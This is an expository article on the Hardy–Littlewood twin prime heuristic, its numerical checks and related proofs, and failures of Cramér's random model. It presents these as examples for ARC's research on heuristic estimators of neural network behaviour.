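# Hardy–Littlewood prime heuristics as models for ARC's heuristic arguments

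## How the twin prime estimate is made

Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19. They grow scarcer among larger numbers, but the twin prime conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that they never run out. In September 2026, Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI, announced progress on a weaker question about gaps between primes, but he told Han Yangmei (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*, that a solution of the twin prime conjecture was still very far away. Even without a proof, number theorists have a formula that estimates how many twin primes lie below any given limit, and they generally believe that it stays accurate however large the limit. The formula predicts about 8,250 pairs below one million, which is within about 1 per cent of the true count.

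The formula is the simplest case of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. Hardy and Littlewood (1923) proposed the formula in *Some problems of 'Partitio numerorum'; III*, along with similar ones for many other patterns of primes. Today people usually reach it with a heuristic argument, which works step by step to a best estimate but is not a proof, because it fills some gaps with a default assumption. Here the default is to treat the primes as if they were picked at random.

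The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems doing what their developers intend, and its interest in twin primes is indirect. ARC wants to estimate how a trained neural network will behave, including how often it will do something disastrous. Such a network is a fixed calculation, much as the primes are a fixed set. Proofs about large networks are out of reach, and sampling misses rare events. If a failure occurs once in a billion inputs, running the network on a million inputs will probably not reveal it. The remaining option is to reason from the structure of the calculation to a best guess. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses the twin prime estimate as its first example of this kind of reasoning and leaves machine learning to an appendix. Its main question is whether the rules of such reasoning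 can be stated exactly enough for a program, called a heuristic estimator, to apply them.

### Multiplying two probabilities

The estimate starts from the prime number theorem, which gives the frequency of primes near a large number x as about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million, the logarithm is about 13.8, so roughly one number in fourteen is prime. This is a frequency over many numbers, and any particular number is either prime or not. The heuristic step is to treat the frequency as each number's probability of being prime.

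Harald Cramér turned this reading into a model, a random set that contains each integer n above 2 independently with probability 1/ln n. One works out what is almost certain to be true of the random set and guesses that it is also true of the primes. *Goldbach a curious conjecture* (2019), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, calls this guess nonsense because the primes are a deterministic sequence, but "interesting nonsense" because it is so useful for finding conjectures. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of the 105 pages that Wikipedia then listed as unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that the Cramér model supports about 30 per cent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no independent check on their judgement of what counts as a convincing argument.

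The estimate depends on the presumption of independence, whether or not it is made within the model. If one has estimates for the probabilities of two events A and B and knows of no relation between them, the presumption is to estimate the probability of both as P(A) × P(B). A more general version estimates the expected value of the product of two quantities X and Y as the expected value of X times that of Y. ARC defends the rule by arguing that anyone who has to give a figure for P(A and B), and has no reason to suspect a positive or negative correlation, can hardly give any other.

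For twin primes, pick x at random from 1 to N. The prime number theorem gives

P(x is prime) ≈ 1/ln N and P(x + 2 is prime) ≈ 1/ln N.

Nobody can calculate the probability that both are prime, so the presumption of independence supplies it:

P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/(ln N)².

Multiplying by the N available values of x gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, or about 5,240 up to one million. This estimate is too low, for reasons given below, but it grows without limit as N increases. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, independent events whose probabilities add up to infinity happen infinitely often with probability 1. So if we also treat different pairs as independent, the argument assigns the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

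Christiano and colleagues do not claim any of this is new. They follow a 2012 weblog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture*. Tao's "basic" heuristic is that events with no obvious reason to be strongly correlated should behave as if they were independent. His "advanced" heuristic is that events with an obvious correlation, and no other suspected one, should behave as if they were independent once one has fixed whatever causes the correlation. The estimate N/(ln N)² uses only the basic heuristic. Tao concedes that both need "a subjective and ad hoc determination of what an 'obvious reason' is". Number theorists rely on shared judgement to decide this, but a program would need that judgement made explicit.

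### How a probability of 1 can be wrong

The calculation does not depend on the gap between the primes being 2. For pairs (n, n + 1), it also gives about N/(ln N)² prime pairs up to N and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. In fact the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

Christiano and colleagues use this example to separate two kinds of uncertainty, the first of which is chance. The simple estimate gives a random pair (x, x + 2) between 10,000 and 10,100 about a 1 in 100 probability of being a twin prime, so the expected number of pairs in the interval is about one. The number of pairs should roughly follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, as does the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 1 per cent of the time. The probability of finding none is about 37 per cent. The interval contains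 four pairs, which begin at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. Under this distribution, four or more pairs would occur about one time in fifty, which is unusual but not a reason to abandon the method.

The other kind is defeasibility, which means that a further argument may overturn the estimate, however close to 0 or 1 it is. Assuming independence, the probability that there are infinitely many prime pairs (n, n + 1) is 1. That estimate made no allowance for the assumption being false, and it drops to 0 once we take into account that either n or n + 1 must be even. ARC accepts this as part of what heuristic probabilities mean. A heuristic probability of 1 for the twin prime conjecture therefore doesn't measure how likely it is that someone will find an overlooked relation between n and n + 2. Confidence that no one will has to come from elsewhere, for instance from a search for correlations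 that is unlikely to find any more.

### The correction, prime by prime

For twin primes, the search for relations between n and n + 2 begins with divisibility by small primes, here 2 and 3. A prime above 3 must leave remainder 1 or 5 on division by 6. By a theorem, primes split evenly between these two classes, so the frequency of primes in each is three times the average, or 3/ln N. If n leaves remainder 1, then n + 2 is a multiple of 3, so in any twin prime pair above 3, n must leave remainder 5, as one number in six does. Neither n nor n + 2 then has 2 or 3 as a factor. With no other relation known, we multiply the two frequencies to get 3/ln N × 3/ln N = 9/(ln N)². Since this applies to a sixth of all n, the overall estimate is 1.5/(ln N)², which is 1.5 times the earlier estimate.

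This is an application of Tao's advanced heuristic. The primality of n and the primality of n + 2 are correlated because both depend on the remainders of n modulo small primes. Once those remainders are fixed, the two events are, as far as anyone knows, independent. The independence assumption is the same as in the first estimate, but less is now assumed because the effects of 2 and 3 are calculated exactly.

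Larger primes need no new idea. Remainders modulo different primes occur in every combination equally often (this is the Chinese remainder theorem), so one can correct for each prime p separately and multiply the corrections. Consider a general pattern of k shifts, such as (0, 2) for twin primes, and let v(p) be the number of different remainders that the shifts leave on division by p. To keep all k numbers free of the factor p, n must avoid v(p) of the p possible remainders, which it does with probability 1 − v(p)/p. The independent estimate had in effect used (1 − 1/p)^k, the probability that k unrelated numbers all escape division by p. The correction is the ratio of the two:

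(1 − v(p)/p) / (1 − 1/p)^k.

For twin primes, k is 2. At p = 2, the shifts 0 and 2 leave the same remainder, so v(2) = 1 and the factor is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. This is because n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd, which makes it twice as likely as an arbitrary number to be prime. At every odd prime, the two shifts leave different remainders and the factor is less than 1. For example, a prime n above 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 3, so n + 2 leaves 0 or 1 and is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third. The factor at 3 is therefore (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. At 5 it is (3/5)/(16/25) = 15/16, and at 7 it is (5/7)/(36/49) = 35/36.

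The running product goes 2, 1.5, 1.406, 1.367. For an odd prime p the factor equals 1 − 1/(p − 1)², which approaches 1 so fast that the product over all primes settles down, at about 1.3203. This limit is the Hardy–Littlewood constant for twin primes. ARC's paper writes it as 2C₂, where C₂ = 0.660... is the "twin prime constant", and describes the net effect as an increase of about 30 per cent. (It also makes the four pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 less odd. The expected number rises to about 1.6, and four or more should then turn up about one time in fourteen.)

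The pair (n, n + 1) provides a check on the formula. Its shifts, 0 and 1, cover both remainders modulo 2, so v(2) = 2, the factor at 2 is zero, and the whole estimate is correctly zero. Applying the correction from the start would have prevented the false prediction. The corrected estimate is still defeasible, because it includes every correlation that comes from divisibility by a fixed prime but rests on the assumption that no other kind is large enough to matter.

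### The general conjecture

One more adjustment concerns size. The frequency 1/ln N is right for numbers near N, but smaller numbers are prime more often, so the frequency should vary along the way. That replaces N/(ln N)^k by an integral. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture says that the number of n up to N for which all k members of a pattern are prime is approximately

C × ∫ dt/(ln t)^k, with t running from 2 to N,

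where the Hardy–Littlewood constant C is the product of the factors (1 − v(p)/p)/(1 − 1/p)^k over all primes p. "Approximately" has an exact meaning when C is not zero: the ratio of the true count to the formula tends to 1 as N grows.

The integral and N/(ln N)^k are interchangeable in the limit, since their ratio tends to 1, but they differ substantially at any size that people can check. For k = 2, the integral equals N/(ln N)² multiplied by 1 + 2/ln N + 6/(ln N)² and further terms, and this multiplier is about 1.19 at one million. With the constant included, the simpler formula gives about 6,920 twin primes below a million and the integral gives about 8,250. Hardy and Littlewood report that Viggo Brun, a Norwegian pioneer of sieve methods, had tried to estimate the constant from actual counts without accounting for this difference and got a value "seriously in error".

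A pattern of k shifts is admissible if, for every prime, the shifts miss at least one remainder. Only primes up to k need checking, because k shifts cannot cover more than k remainders. The pattern (0, 2, 4) is not admissible, because its shifts leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 modulo 3. One of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is therefore always a multiple of 3, and the only such triple of primes is 3, 5, 7. The pattern (0, 2, 6) avoids this problem, because its shifts leave only the remainders 0 and 2 modulo 3. The first prime triples with this pattern are (5, 7, 11), (11, 13, 17) and (17, 19, 23), and the conjecture predicts infinitely many. The table gives the correction factors for these patterns and for pairs that differ by 1 and by 6.

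| Pattern | Factor at 2 | Factor at 3 | Factor at 5 | Factor at 7 | Product over all primes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 35/36 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 35/36 | about 1.3203 |
| (0, 6) | 2 | 3/2 | 15/16 | 35/36 | about 2.6406 |
| (0, 2, 4) | 4 | 0 | 25/32 | 49/54 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 6) | 4 | 9/8 | 25/32 | 49/54 | about 2.8582 |

Some of these predictions are far from obvious. Pairs of primes that differ by 6 should be twice as common as twin primes, entirely because 6 is a multiple of 3. A prime n above 3 is not a multiple of 3, so n + 6 cannot be one either. Among groups of four, (0, 4, 6, 10) should occur twice as often as (0, 2, 6, 8), because its shifts have three different remainders modulo 5, while the shifts of (0, 2, 6, 8) have four. The uncorrected Cramér model, in which odd and even numbers are equally likely to be chosen as primes, gives the same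 frequency for all patterns of the same length.

### Hardy and Littlewood's own derivation

Hardy and Littlewood did not get their formulas by multiplying probabilities. They thought any formula about primes deduced from probability was likely to have a wrong constant factor, and they had two examples from Goldbach's problem, which asks in how many ways an even number is the sum of two primes. A formula that J. J. Sylvester published in 1871 was wrong by a factor of about 1.12, and the one that Brun's argument of 1915 led to was wrong by about 1.26.

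They traced such errors to multiplying probabilities as if divisibility by different primes were always independent. A number n is prime if no prime up to its square root divides it, so one might estimate the probability that n is prime as the product of (1 − 1/p) over those primes. That gives about 1.12/ln n, which is 12 per cent too high. One could equally well let p run up to n, which halves the product to about 0.56/ln n. The multiplication is exact for any fixed set of primes, but it fails when the set grows with n, because divisibility by many large primes is no longer independent. Christiano and colleagues offer a heuristic derivation of the prime number theorem from the same product, with p running up to n. They treat the frequency of smaller primes as unknown, solve the resulting recurrence and obtain the correct answer, 1/ln n. But the product over the actual primes is still about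 0.56/ln n, so the equation they solve is not quite true of the primes.

The derivation of the twin prime constant avoids this error by using ratios. The prime number theorem, which is proved, fixes the overall size, and the small primes affect the estimate only through the ratio of 1 − v(p)/p to (1 − 1/p)^k. Multiplying 1 − v(p)/p alone over all primes up to the square root of N gives an estimate for twin primes that is about 26 per cent too high, the same factor as in Brun's case.

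Hardy and Littlewood instead used their circle method, which turns counting into estimating an integral. They gave each prime p the weight ln p and formed the power series f(x), the sum of (ln p)x^p over all primes. Multiplying f by its complex conjugate and a factor that selects the difference k, then integrating around a circle just inside the circle of radius 1, gives a weighted count of the pairs of primes that differ by k. The function f has its main peaks near points whose angle is a simple fraction a/q of a full turn, and the height of each peak depends on how primes are spread over the remainders modulo q. Hardy and Littlewood cut the circle into arcs around these fractions, replaced f on each arc with its leading approximation and added the pieces. Their sum over all q, the "singular series", factors into a product over primes, and for k = 2 the product is again 1.3203.

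The probabilistic argument and the circle method both get the constant from remainders modulo small numbers, but they leave different steps unproved. The probabilistic argument assumes that no correlation remains once the remainders are fixed. The circle method assumes that the errors on all the arcs have a small sum. This is a claim about a definite function, so one can measure how far short the known bounds fall. For Goldbach's problem, which has almost the same analysis, Hardy and Littlewood's best bound for the error was too large by a factor of roughly n^(1/4), even under the strongest assumption they considered. For patterns of three or more primes, they stated the missing step as an assumption, "Hypothesis X", and deduced the general formula from it.

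Hardy and Littlewood's strongest assumption was the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a family of functions that includes Riemann's zeta function. They needed only a weaker version to show that every large odd number is the sum of three odd primes. For pairs of primes, they wrote that they had nothing approaching a rigorous proof, even with the full hypothesis. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with artificial intelligence, the subject of Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), therefore does not by itself make their argument for twin primes rigorous.

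Hardy and Littlewood called this part of their paper "frankly conjectural". In a footnote they said that probability is a notion "of philosophy or physics" and does not belong in pure mathematics. But they had no proof to offer instead, and they asked mathematicians interested in computation to test the formulas against actual primes.

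## What counts and proofs say about the predictions

Number theorists have since run the numerical tests that Hardy and Littlewood asked for, up to 10^18. The table compares three estimates of the number of twin primes with the true counts. The count up to 10^18 comes from Tomás Oliveira e Silva of the University of Aveiro.

| | Up to one million | Up to 10^18 |
|---|---|---|
| N/(ln N)² | 5,239 (36 per cent too low) | 582 trillion (28 per cent too low) |
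| 1.3203 × N/(ln N)² | 6,917 (15 per cent too low) | 769 trillion (5 per cent too low) |
| 1.3203 × ∫ dt/(ln t)² | 8,248 (1 per cent too high) | 808,675,901,493,606 |
| True count | 8,169 | 808,675,888,577,436 |

At 10^18 the full formula is too high by 12,916,170 pairs, or about one part in 63 million. If twin primes were scattered at random with the predicted frequency, their number would typically differ from the prediction by about the square root of the count. This square root is 91 at one million, where the actual error is 79, and 28 million at 10^18. A formula that gives only frequencies could hardly do better. A wrong constant would be easy to detect. One 26 per cent too high, like the one Brun's argument led to, would miss the count at 10^18 by about seven million times the random scatter.

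Other patterns fit about as well. Below 100 million there are 440,312 twin prime pairs and 879,908 pairs of primes that differ by 6, a ratio of 1.998 compared with the predicted 2. The pattern (0, 2, 6) occurs 55,600 times in the same range, compared with a prediction of 55,490.

In ARC's terms, the agreement between the counts and the formula is inductive support, which is distinct from the support the heuristic argument itself provides. It cannot show that there are infinitely many twin primes, or that the ratio of the count to the formula tends to 1. Some trends in prime counts hold as far as anyone has computed but eventually fail. The strength of this support therefore depends on whether anything could change how primes are distributed at very large sizes without a visible effect below 10^18. Until 2026, number theorists could not rule out one possible cause of such a change, a Siegel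 zero.

### Cases with a proof

For a single prime, the Hardy–Littlewood formula is the prime number theorem. Nobody has proved the formula for any admissible pattern of two or more primes at fixed distances. Sieve methods, which count numbers by removing those with small factors, show that for large N, the number of twin primes up to N is less than four times the prediction.

Much more is known when the distances can vary. Ben Green and Terence Tao, who completed the proof in 2012 with Tamar Ziegler, showed that the same recipe gives the right count for a large class of linear patterns, such as four primes in arithmetic progression, n, n + d, n + 2d and n + 3d, with both n and d varying. The corrections work as they do for twin primes. All four numbers are odd only if n is odd and d is even, which happens for one choice in four. Four unrelated numbers would all be odd one time in sixteen,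 so the factor at 2 is 4. The factor at 3 is 9/8, because d must be a multiple of 3 and n must not be. With the larger primes included, the prediction is about 0.476 × N²/(ln N)⁴ progressions up to N. They proved that the ratio of the true number to the predicted number tends to 1 as N grows.

The theorem does not cover twin primes because n determines n + 2. In an arithmetic progression, n + d can still take almost any value once n is fixed, and the proof depends on averaging over those values.

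In 2019, Kaisa Matomäki, Maksym Radziwiłł and Tao averaged over the distance between two primes and proved that the predicted number of prime pairs (n, n + h) up to N is right for almost all even h up to about N^(1/4), where "almost all" means that the share of exceptions tends to zero. This rules out a general mistake in how the predicted constant depends on h, but the prediction could still be wrong for a particular distance, such as h = 2.

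Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman proved a complete analogue of the twin prime prediction for polynomials with coefficients in a finite field, where polynomials that do not factor take the place of primes. They showed that pairs of these polynomials with a fixed difference occur as often as the Hardy–Littlewood recipe predicts, constant included. The field must have more than 685,090p² elements, where p is its characteristic, the smallest number of 1s that add up to zero. Their proof uses the fact that, among polynomials with the same derivative, whether the number of factors is odd or even follows a repeating rule that they could analyse. Whole numbers have no useful derivative, so the proof does not carry over to them. The result is still good evidence that the heuristic reasoning is sound, because the argument for polynomials matches the one for whole numbers step by step.

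### Bounded gaps

Another weaker form of the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Yitang Zhang first proved this in 2013, for a distance of 70 million. James Maynard then lowered the distance to 600, and the Polymath project, an online collaboration, lowered it to 246 (Stadlmann 2026, *Bounded gaps between primes*).

The method starts from an admissible pattern of k shifts and gives each n a nonnegative weight, which tends to be larger when the k numbers formed by adding the shifts to n have no small factors. If the weighted average number of primes among these k numbers exceeds 1, some n gives at least two primes, which differ by at most the length of the pattern. The shortest admissible pattern with 50 shifts has length 246, and the shortest with 49 has length 240. Lowering the bound requires an average above 1 with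 fewer shifts.

Calculating the average requires knowing how evenly primes spread over the remainders modulo many numbers q. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem supplies this, on average, for q up to roughly the square root of N. Later estimates like Zhang's cover larger q, but only those with many small factors. Stadlmann combined the two and reached 240. She presented this as a proof of concept because limited computing resources had kept her from trying a larger calculation.

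Stadlmann made her bound public on 31 August, and the record then fell several times within a few days. On 3 September the company Axiom Math announced 212, in work that theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, described as based on hers. Anthropic followed with 188 and OpenAI with 186. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026) appeared a day later, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from prompts by the mathematician Romyar Sharifi. Weijie Su told Han that he had started working on the problem on 15 August with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which reached 240, then 188 and finally 186.

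Su did not consider 186 a major mathematical advance. The step from 188 to 186 had taken the most work, and he saw no reason to think the same approach would get below 100.

These theorems provide little information about the Hardy–Littlewood formula. They show that at least one even distance up to 182 occurs infinitely often between primes, but not which one. They also guarantee far fewer pairs than the formula, which predicts N/(ln N)² times a constant for each even distance. With a pattern of k shifts, the method finds on the order of N/(ln N)^k pairs, and k is still in the dozens.

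### The parity barrier

If the unproved generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is true, primes are spread evenly enough over the remainders for much larger q, and the bound drops to 6. Arguments that use only this kind of information cannot lower it further because of the parity barrier.

Suppose each number is assigned a plus sign if it has an even number of prime factors and a minus sign if it has an odd number, so that every prime gets a minus. As far as anyone can tell, the signs behave like coin tosses with respect to remainders, so discarding all the numbers with one sign would leave the data a sieve uses about the same apart from a factor of 2. Keeping only those n for which n and n + 2 have opposite signs would also leave the data about the same apart from a factor of 2, but it would remove every twin prime, because two primes have the same sign. The sieve therefore cannot prove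 that the original set contains any twin primes.

The same reasoning explains why the limit is 6. Among n, n + 2 and n + 6, two numbers must share a sign, because there are only two signs. A sieve can use this to find two primes in the triple, but it cannot guarantee that they are 2 or 4 apart, because it cannot rule out that numbers at those distances always have opposite signs and only n and n + 6 agree.

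In 1973 Chen Jingrun proved that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 has at most two prime factors. He met the same barrier, because a sieve alone cannot tell whether p + 2 has one prime factor or two. Su told Han that this difficulty was structural and that finer numerical optimisation would not remove it.

The barrier limits a method of proof and is not evidence against the conjecture. The heuristic argument rests on exactly the assumption that cannot be proved with the sieve, that the signs of n and n + 2 are unrelated. Anyone who doubts the twin prime estimate has to suppose that the signs are related in some way that does not show up in remainders.

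### What the Riemann hypothesis settles

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Tao (2026) called it enormous and expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge released the proof entirely in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The original ran to about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Within a week Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, and both versions passed independent checks.

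The Riemann hypothesis would limit how far the number of primes up to x can stray from the estimate ∫ dt/ln t. Each zero of Riemann's zeta function in the critical strip adds a wave to the error, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. The hypothesis is that all these real parts are 1/2. If so, no wave grows faster than about the square root of x, and the error is below √x × ln x/(8π) for x of at least 2,657. At 10^18 this bound is 1.65 billion, and the actual error is 22 million in a total of about 25 quadrillion primes. Cramér's random set also has errors of roughly square-root size, so if the hypothesis is true, the primes stay about as close to their average as a random set would.

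That statement is about single primes, and it would still be true if twin primes stopped at some point. For example, removing one member of every twin pair beyond 10^18 would change the overall count by far more than the hypothesis allows, but one could replace each removed number with a nearby one that forms no pair. The count would then barely change, even though there would be no twin primes beyond 10^18.

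The proof covers the zeta function and the related Dirichlet L-functions, which track how primes divide among the remainders modulo a number q. Each L-function corresponds to a Dirichlet character, which is a type of periodic pattern. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide to the code, states the second part of the theorem as follows: for every Dirichlet character, every zero of its L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. The Hardy–Littlewood constant depends on primes being spread evenly over remainders, and the theorem therefore gives that even spread an error bound close to the best possible.

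Even this adds little for prime pairs. The generalised hypothesis controls the remainders well for each q up to about the square root of N, but the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem already gave nearly the same control on average, which is all the bounded-gaps method needs. The parity barrier also remains, because the new information is still about remainders. Later extensions don't cover pairs either. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extends the method to larger number systems, where the functions again describe individual primes.

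### Siegel zeros

The generalised Riemann hypothesis would rule out Siegel zeros, a long-standing threat to the random picture of the primes. Some Dirichlet characters modulo q take the value 1 on half of the remainders that share no factor with q and −1 on the other half. A Siegel zero, or Landau–Siegel zero, is a real zero β of the L-function of such a character χ that is closer to 1 than a small fixed multiple of 1/ln q.

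If one existed, the frequency of primes near x with remainder a would be roughly the usual frequency multiplied by

1 − χ(a) × x^(β − 1).

Because β is so close to 1, the power of x would stay near 1 over a long range of x. Remainders with χ(a) = 1 would contain almost no primes in that range, and those with χ(a) = −1 would contain twice as many as usual. Pairs of primes that differ by q would be about twice as common as Hardy and Littlewood predict, since adding q does not change the remainder. The effect would eventually fade, so it would not make the conjecture false for that distance, but the formula could be badly wrong up to an enormous size. Counts up to 10^18 could not have revealed the error if q had a thousand digits.

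The number 163 is an example of such a coincidence. Its character has the value −1 at all twelve primes below 41, as if twelve coin tosses had all come up tails. This is connected to 163 being the largest of the nine numbers d for which the number system built from √−d has unique factorisation. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, explains that a very large tenth number of this kind would have produced a Siegel zero. Kurt Heegner ruled out a tenth in 1952, but not Siegel zeros in general. The best general theorem, by Carl Ludwig Siegel, gave no way to calculate how close to 1 a zero might be.

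Zhang also worked on this problem. According to NetEase's *张益唐未竟难题被OpenAI攻破！人类联手GPT-6接力两周，证明只剩5页* (2026), he published attempts in 2007 and 2022, and the second, 111 pages long, reached only a weaker version. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an eight-page paper, by an internal model, that excludes Siegel zeros altogether. The original argument showed only that a suitable constant exists. William Banks found that 0.003 works, Bryce Kerr replaced the most laborious part with the pigeonhole principle, and Green, working with GPT-6 Astra, shortened the proof to five pages.

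Xinzhiyuan's *数学大爆炸！OpenAI 一夜攻克722个数学难题，准黎曼猜想已被证明* (2026) reported that the same release contained a stronger theorem, which states that no Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) noted that human experts had already worked through that proof. Alpöge and Claude's theorem then lowered that bound to 1/2, which is far from 1.

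Roger Heath-Brown proved in 1983 that if there were infinitely many Siegel zeros, there would also be infinitely many twin primes. The Dirichlet character associated with such a zero would mimic the sign that records whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors. This would give the sieve the information it lacks because of the parity barrier. The results of 2026 rule out this route to the twin prime conjecture.

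Both results also match the random model's predictions, with square-root errors and no lasting preference for half of the remainders. They support the method only modestly, because almost all number theorists already expected them. Two conjectures chosen for their fame do not give a success rate for heuristic arguments, and neither tests the assumption about pairs used in the twin prime estimate.

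## Where probabilistic reasoning about numbers has gone wrong

Number theorists know of several cases where this kind of reasoning failed, and in each one the calculation left out some relation between numbers. Anyone who wants to rely on heuristic arguments needs to know whether mathematicians could have found the missing relation before the prediction failed.

### Divisibility by all primes at once

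Hardy and Littlewood criticised one failed estimate, which multiplies 1 − 1/p over the primes p to get the frequency of primes. By Mertens's 1874 theorem, the product is about 0.56/ln x for primes up to x and 1.12/ln x for primes up to √x, while the correct frequency is 1/ln x.

Polya (1959), in *Heuristic Reasoning in the Theory of Numbers*, explained why the first figure is too small. A number up to x with no prime factor up to √x is already prime, so the product should not include factors for primes above √x. *Euler's constant* (2013) explains why the second figure is too large. Mertens's product gives the correct frequency of numbers without prime factors up to z, but only over a very long range. The pattern of divisibility by these primes repeats only after the product of all of them, which has 416 digits for z = 1,000. The numbers below a million are a tiny, atypical part of this pattern.

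Christiano and colleagues nevertheless get 1/ln x from the product up to x. Suppose that the frequency of primes near x is f(x) and that it equals the product. Each prime p lowers the logarithm of the product by about 1/p, and primes near x occur with frequency f(x), so

f′(x)/f(x) = −f(x)/x.

The solutions are f(x) = 1/(ln x + C), where C is a constant, and all of them approach 1/ln x. By Mertens's theorem, the true frequency is about 1.78 times the product. But multiplying by a constant doesn't change the relative rate of change f′/f, so the equation and its solutions stay the same. The answer is correct even though the independence assumption is wrong, so getting the correct answer is not evidence for the assumption.

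The mismatch cancels in the Hardy–Littlewood constant because the small primes enter it only through ratios. Polya reached the same formula for prime pairs by stopping the product at x^0.561, where Mertens's product comes to 1/ln x. He called this trick "unintelligible". The cutoff cancels when one compares the numbers of pairs at two distances. The ratio of pairs at distance d to twin primes should be the product of (p − 1)/(p − 2) over the odd primes p that divide d. For d = 30, this is 2 × 4/3, or 2.667. Polya found a ratio of 2.663 using Derrick and Emma Lehmer's counts up to 30 million.

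In this case, the correction comes from Mertens's theorem, which was already 41 years old when Brun published the argument that leads to a constant 26 per cent too high.

### Short intervals and large gaps

The best-known failure of the Cramér model concerns the number of primes in short intervals. In the model, once x is large, every interval from x to x + (ln x)^λ, with λ above 2, almost certainly contains close to (ln x)^(λ − 1) of the randomly chosen numbers. Pintz (2007) writes in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* that mathematicians believed for about fifty years that the primes do the same, although they knew that the model gives the wrong number of twin primes. In 1985 Helmut Maier disproved this by showing that, for every such λ, there are arbitrarily large x for which the interval contains too many primes by a fixed percentage, and others for which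 it contains too few.

Maier's argument relies on the divisibility pattern being untypical near its start. Let z be somewhat smaller than ln x, and let P be the product of all primes up to z. The numbers just after any multiple of P leave the same remainders modulo these primes as 1, 2, 3, and so on. An interval that starts there therefore has as many numbers with no prime factor up to z as the initial interval of the same length. For length z², that is about 11 per cent fewer than average, the same mismatch as in Mertens. In 1937 Aleksandr Buchstab had worked out the ratio to the average for other lengths. It keeps crossing 1 as the length grows, and at z³ there is a surplus of about half a per cent. Averaged over the intervals after many multiples of P, primes make up the usual share of the numbers with no prime factor up to z, so they show the same surplus or deficit.

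Andrew Granville repaired the model in the 1990s, after it had failed. He first discarded all numbers with a prime factor up to roughly ln x, then chose at random among the rest, with a higher probability to compensate. His random set has the right Hardy–Littlewood constants and also Maier's irregular intervals. Pintz argues that this repair could have come decades earlier. Half of Cramér's random primes are even, which already suggests such a correction, and Buchstab's result would then have revealed the irregularities.

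Sampling intervals at random would probably not have revealed them. Atle Selberg showed that the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude have since proved, implies that almost all intervals of these lengths contain about the expected number of primes.

The change to the model also affects the predicted size of the largest gaps between primes. Cramér's version suggests that the largest gap up to x is about (ln x)², and Granville's suggests at least 1.1229 × (ln x)², because an interval that starts at a multiple of P contains fewer candidates. Computations have not shown which is right. Up to 10^18, the largest gap relative to (ln x)² is the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371, with a ratio of only 0.9206.

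Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, built a random set that resembles a sieve more closely. For each prime p, they choose a remainder at random and remove every number that leaves it when divided by p. A number n belongs to the set if it survives every prime up to about n^0.561, Polya's cutoff. With probability 1, the set satisfies the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture with errors of roughly square-root size, and its largest gaps are at least about Granville's size. These gaps may be larger by a slowly growing factor, because nobody knows how few numbers can survive in an interval when one removes the worst possible remainder for each small prime. Banks, Ford and Tao also proved that infinitely many sufficiently extreme Siegel zeros would make the gaps in their set exceed every fixed multiple of (ln x)². Siegel zeros were excluded in 2026, so they can't cause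 such gaps.

The original Cramér model does well at a shorter scale. Patrick Gallagher proved in 1976 that if the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture holds uniformly enough, the number of primes in an interval of length λ ln x follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, just as in Cramér's random set. This is because the Hardy–Littlewood constants average 1 over all patterns with a given number of shifts. For pairs, the constant is 0 at every odd distance and averages 2 over the even distances. The model is wrong about almost every particular pattern, but the errors cancel in the total over all patterns. The Poisson distribution implies that a share e^(−C) of prime gaps should exceed C times the average gap, and *Long gaps between primes* notes that counts up to 4 × 10^18 match this closely.

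Pintz found another failure, in the total number of primes up to x. In Cramér's model, the total up to 10^18 would typically differ from its expected value by about 155 million, seven times the actual error of 22 million. Cramér had proved in 1920, some fifteen years before he proposed the model, that the average error is smaller than the model implies, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Granville's correction does not remove the discrepancy. Pintz proved that no model that chooses independently from a list of candidates can remove it unless nearly all the candidates are already prime.

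### Two conjectures that conflict

Hardy and Littlewood's 1923 paper contains two conjectures, and in 1974 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards published a proof that at least one of them is false. The second conjecture says that no later interval of y consecutive numbers contains more primes than the first y numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000, and since primes thin out, a later run of 1,000 numbers seems unlikely to contain 169. Scientific American's *2 Plausible Things That Cannot Both Be True* describes this conjecture as even more plausible than the first.

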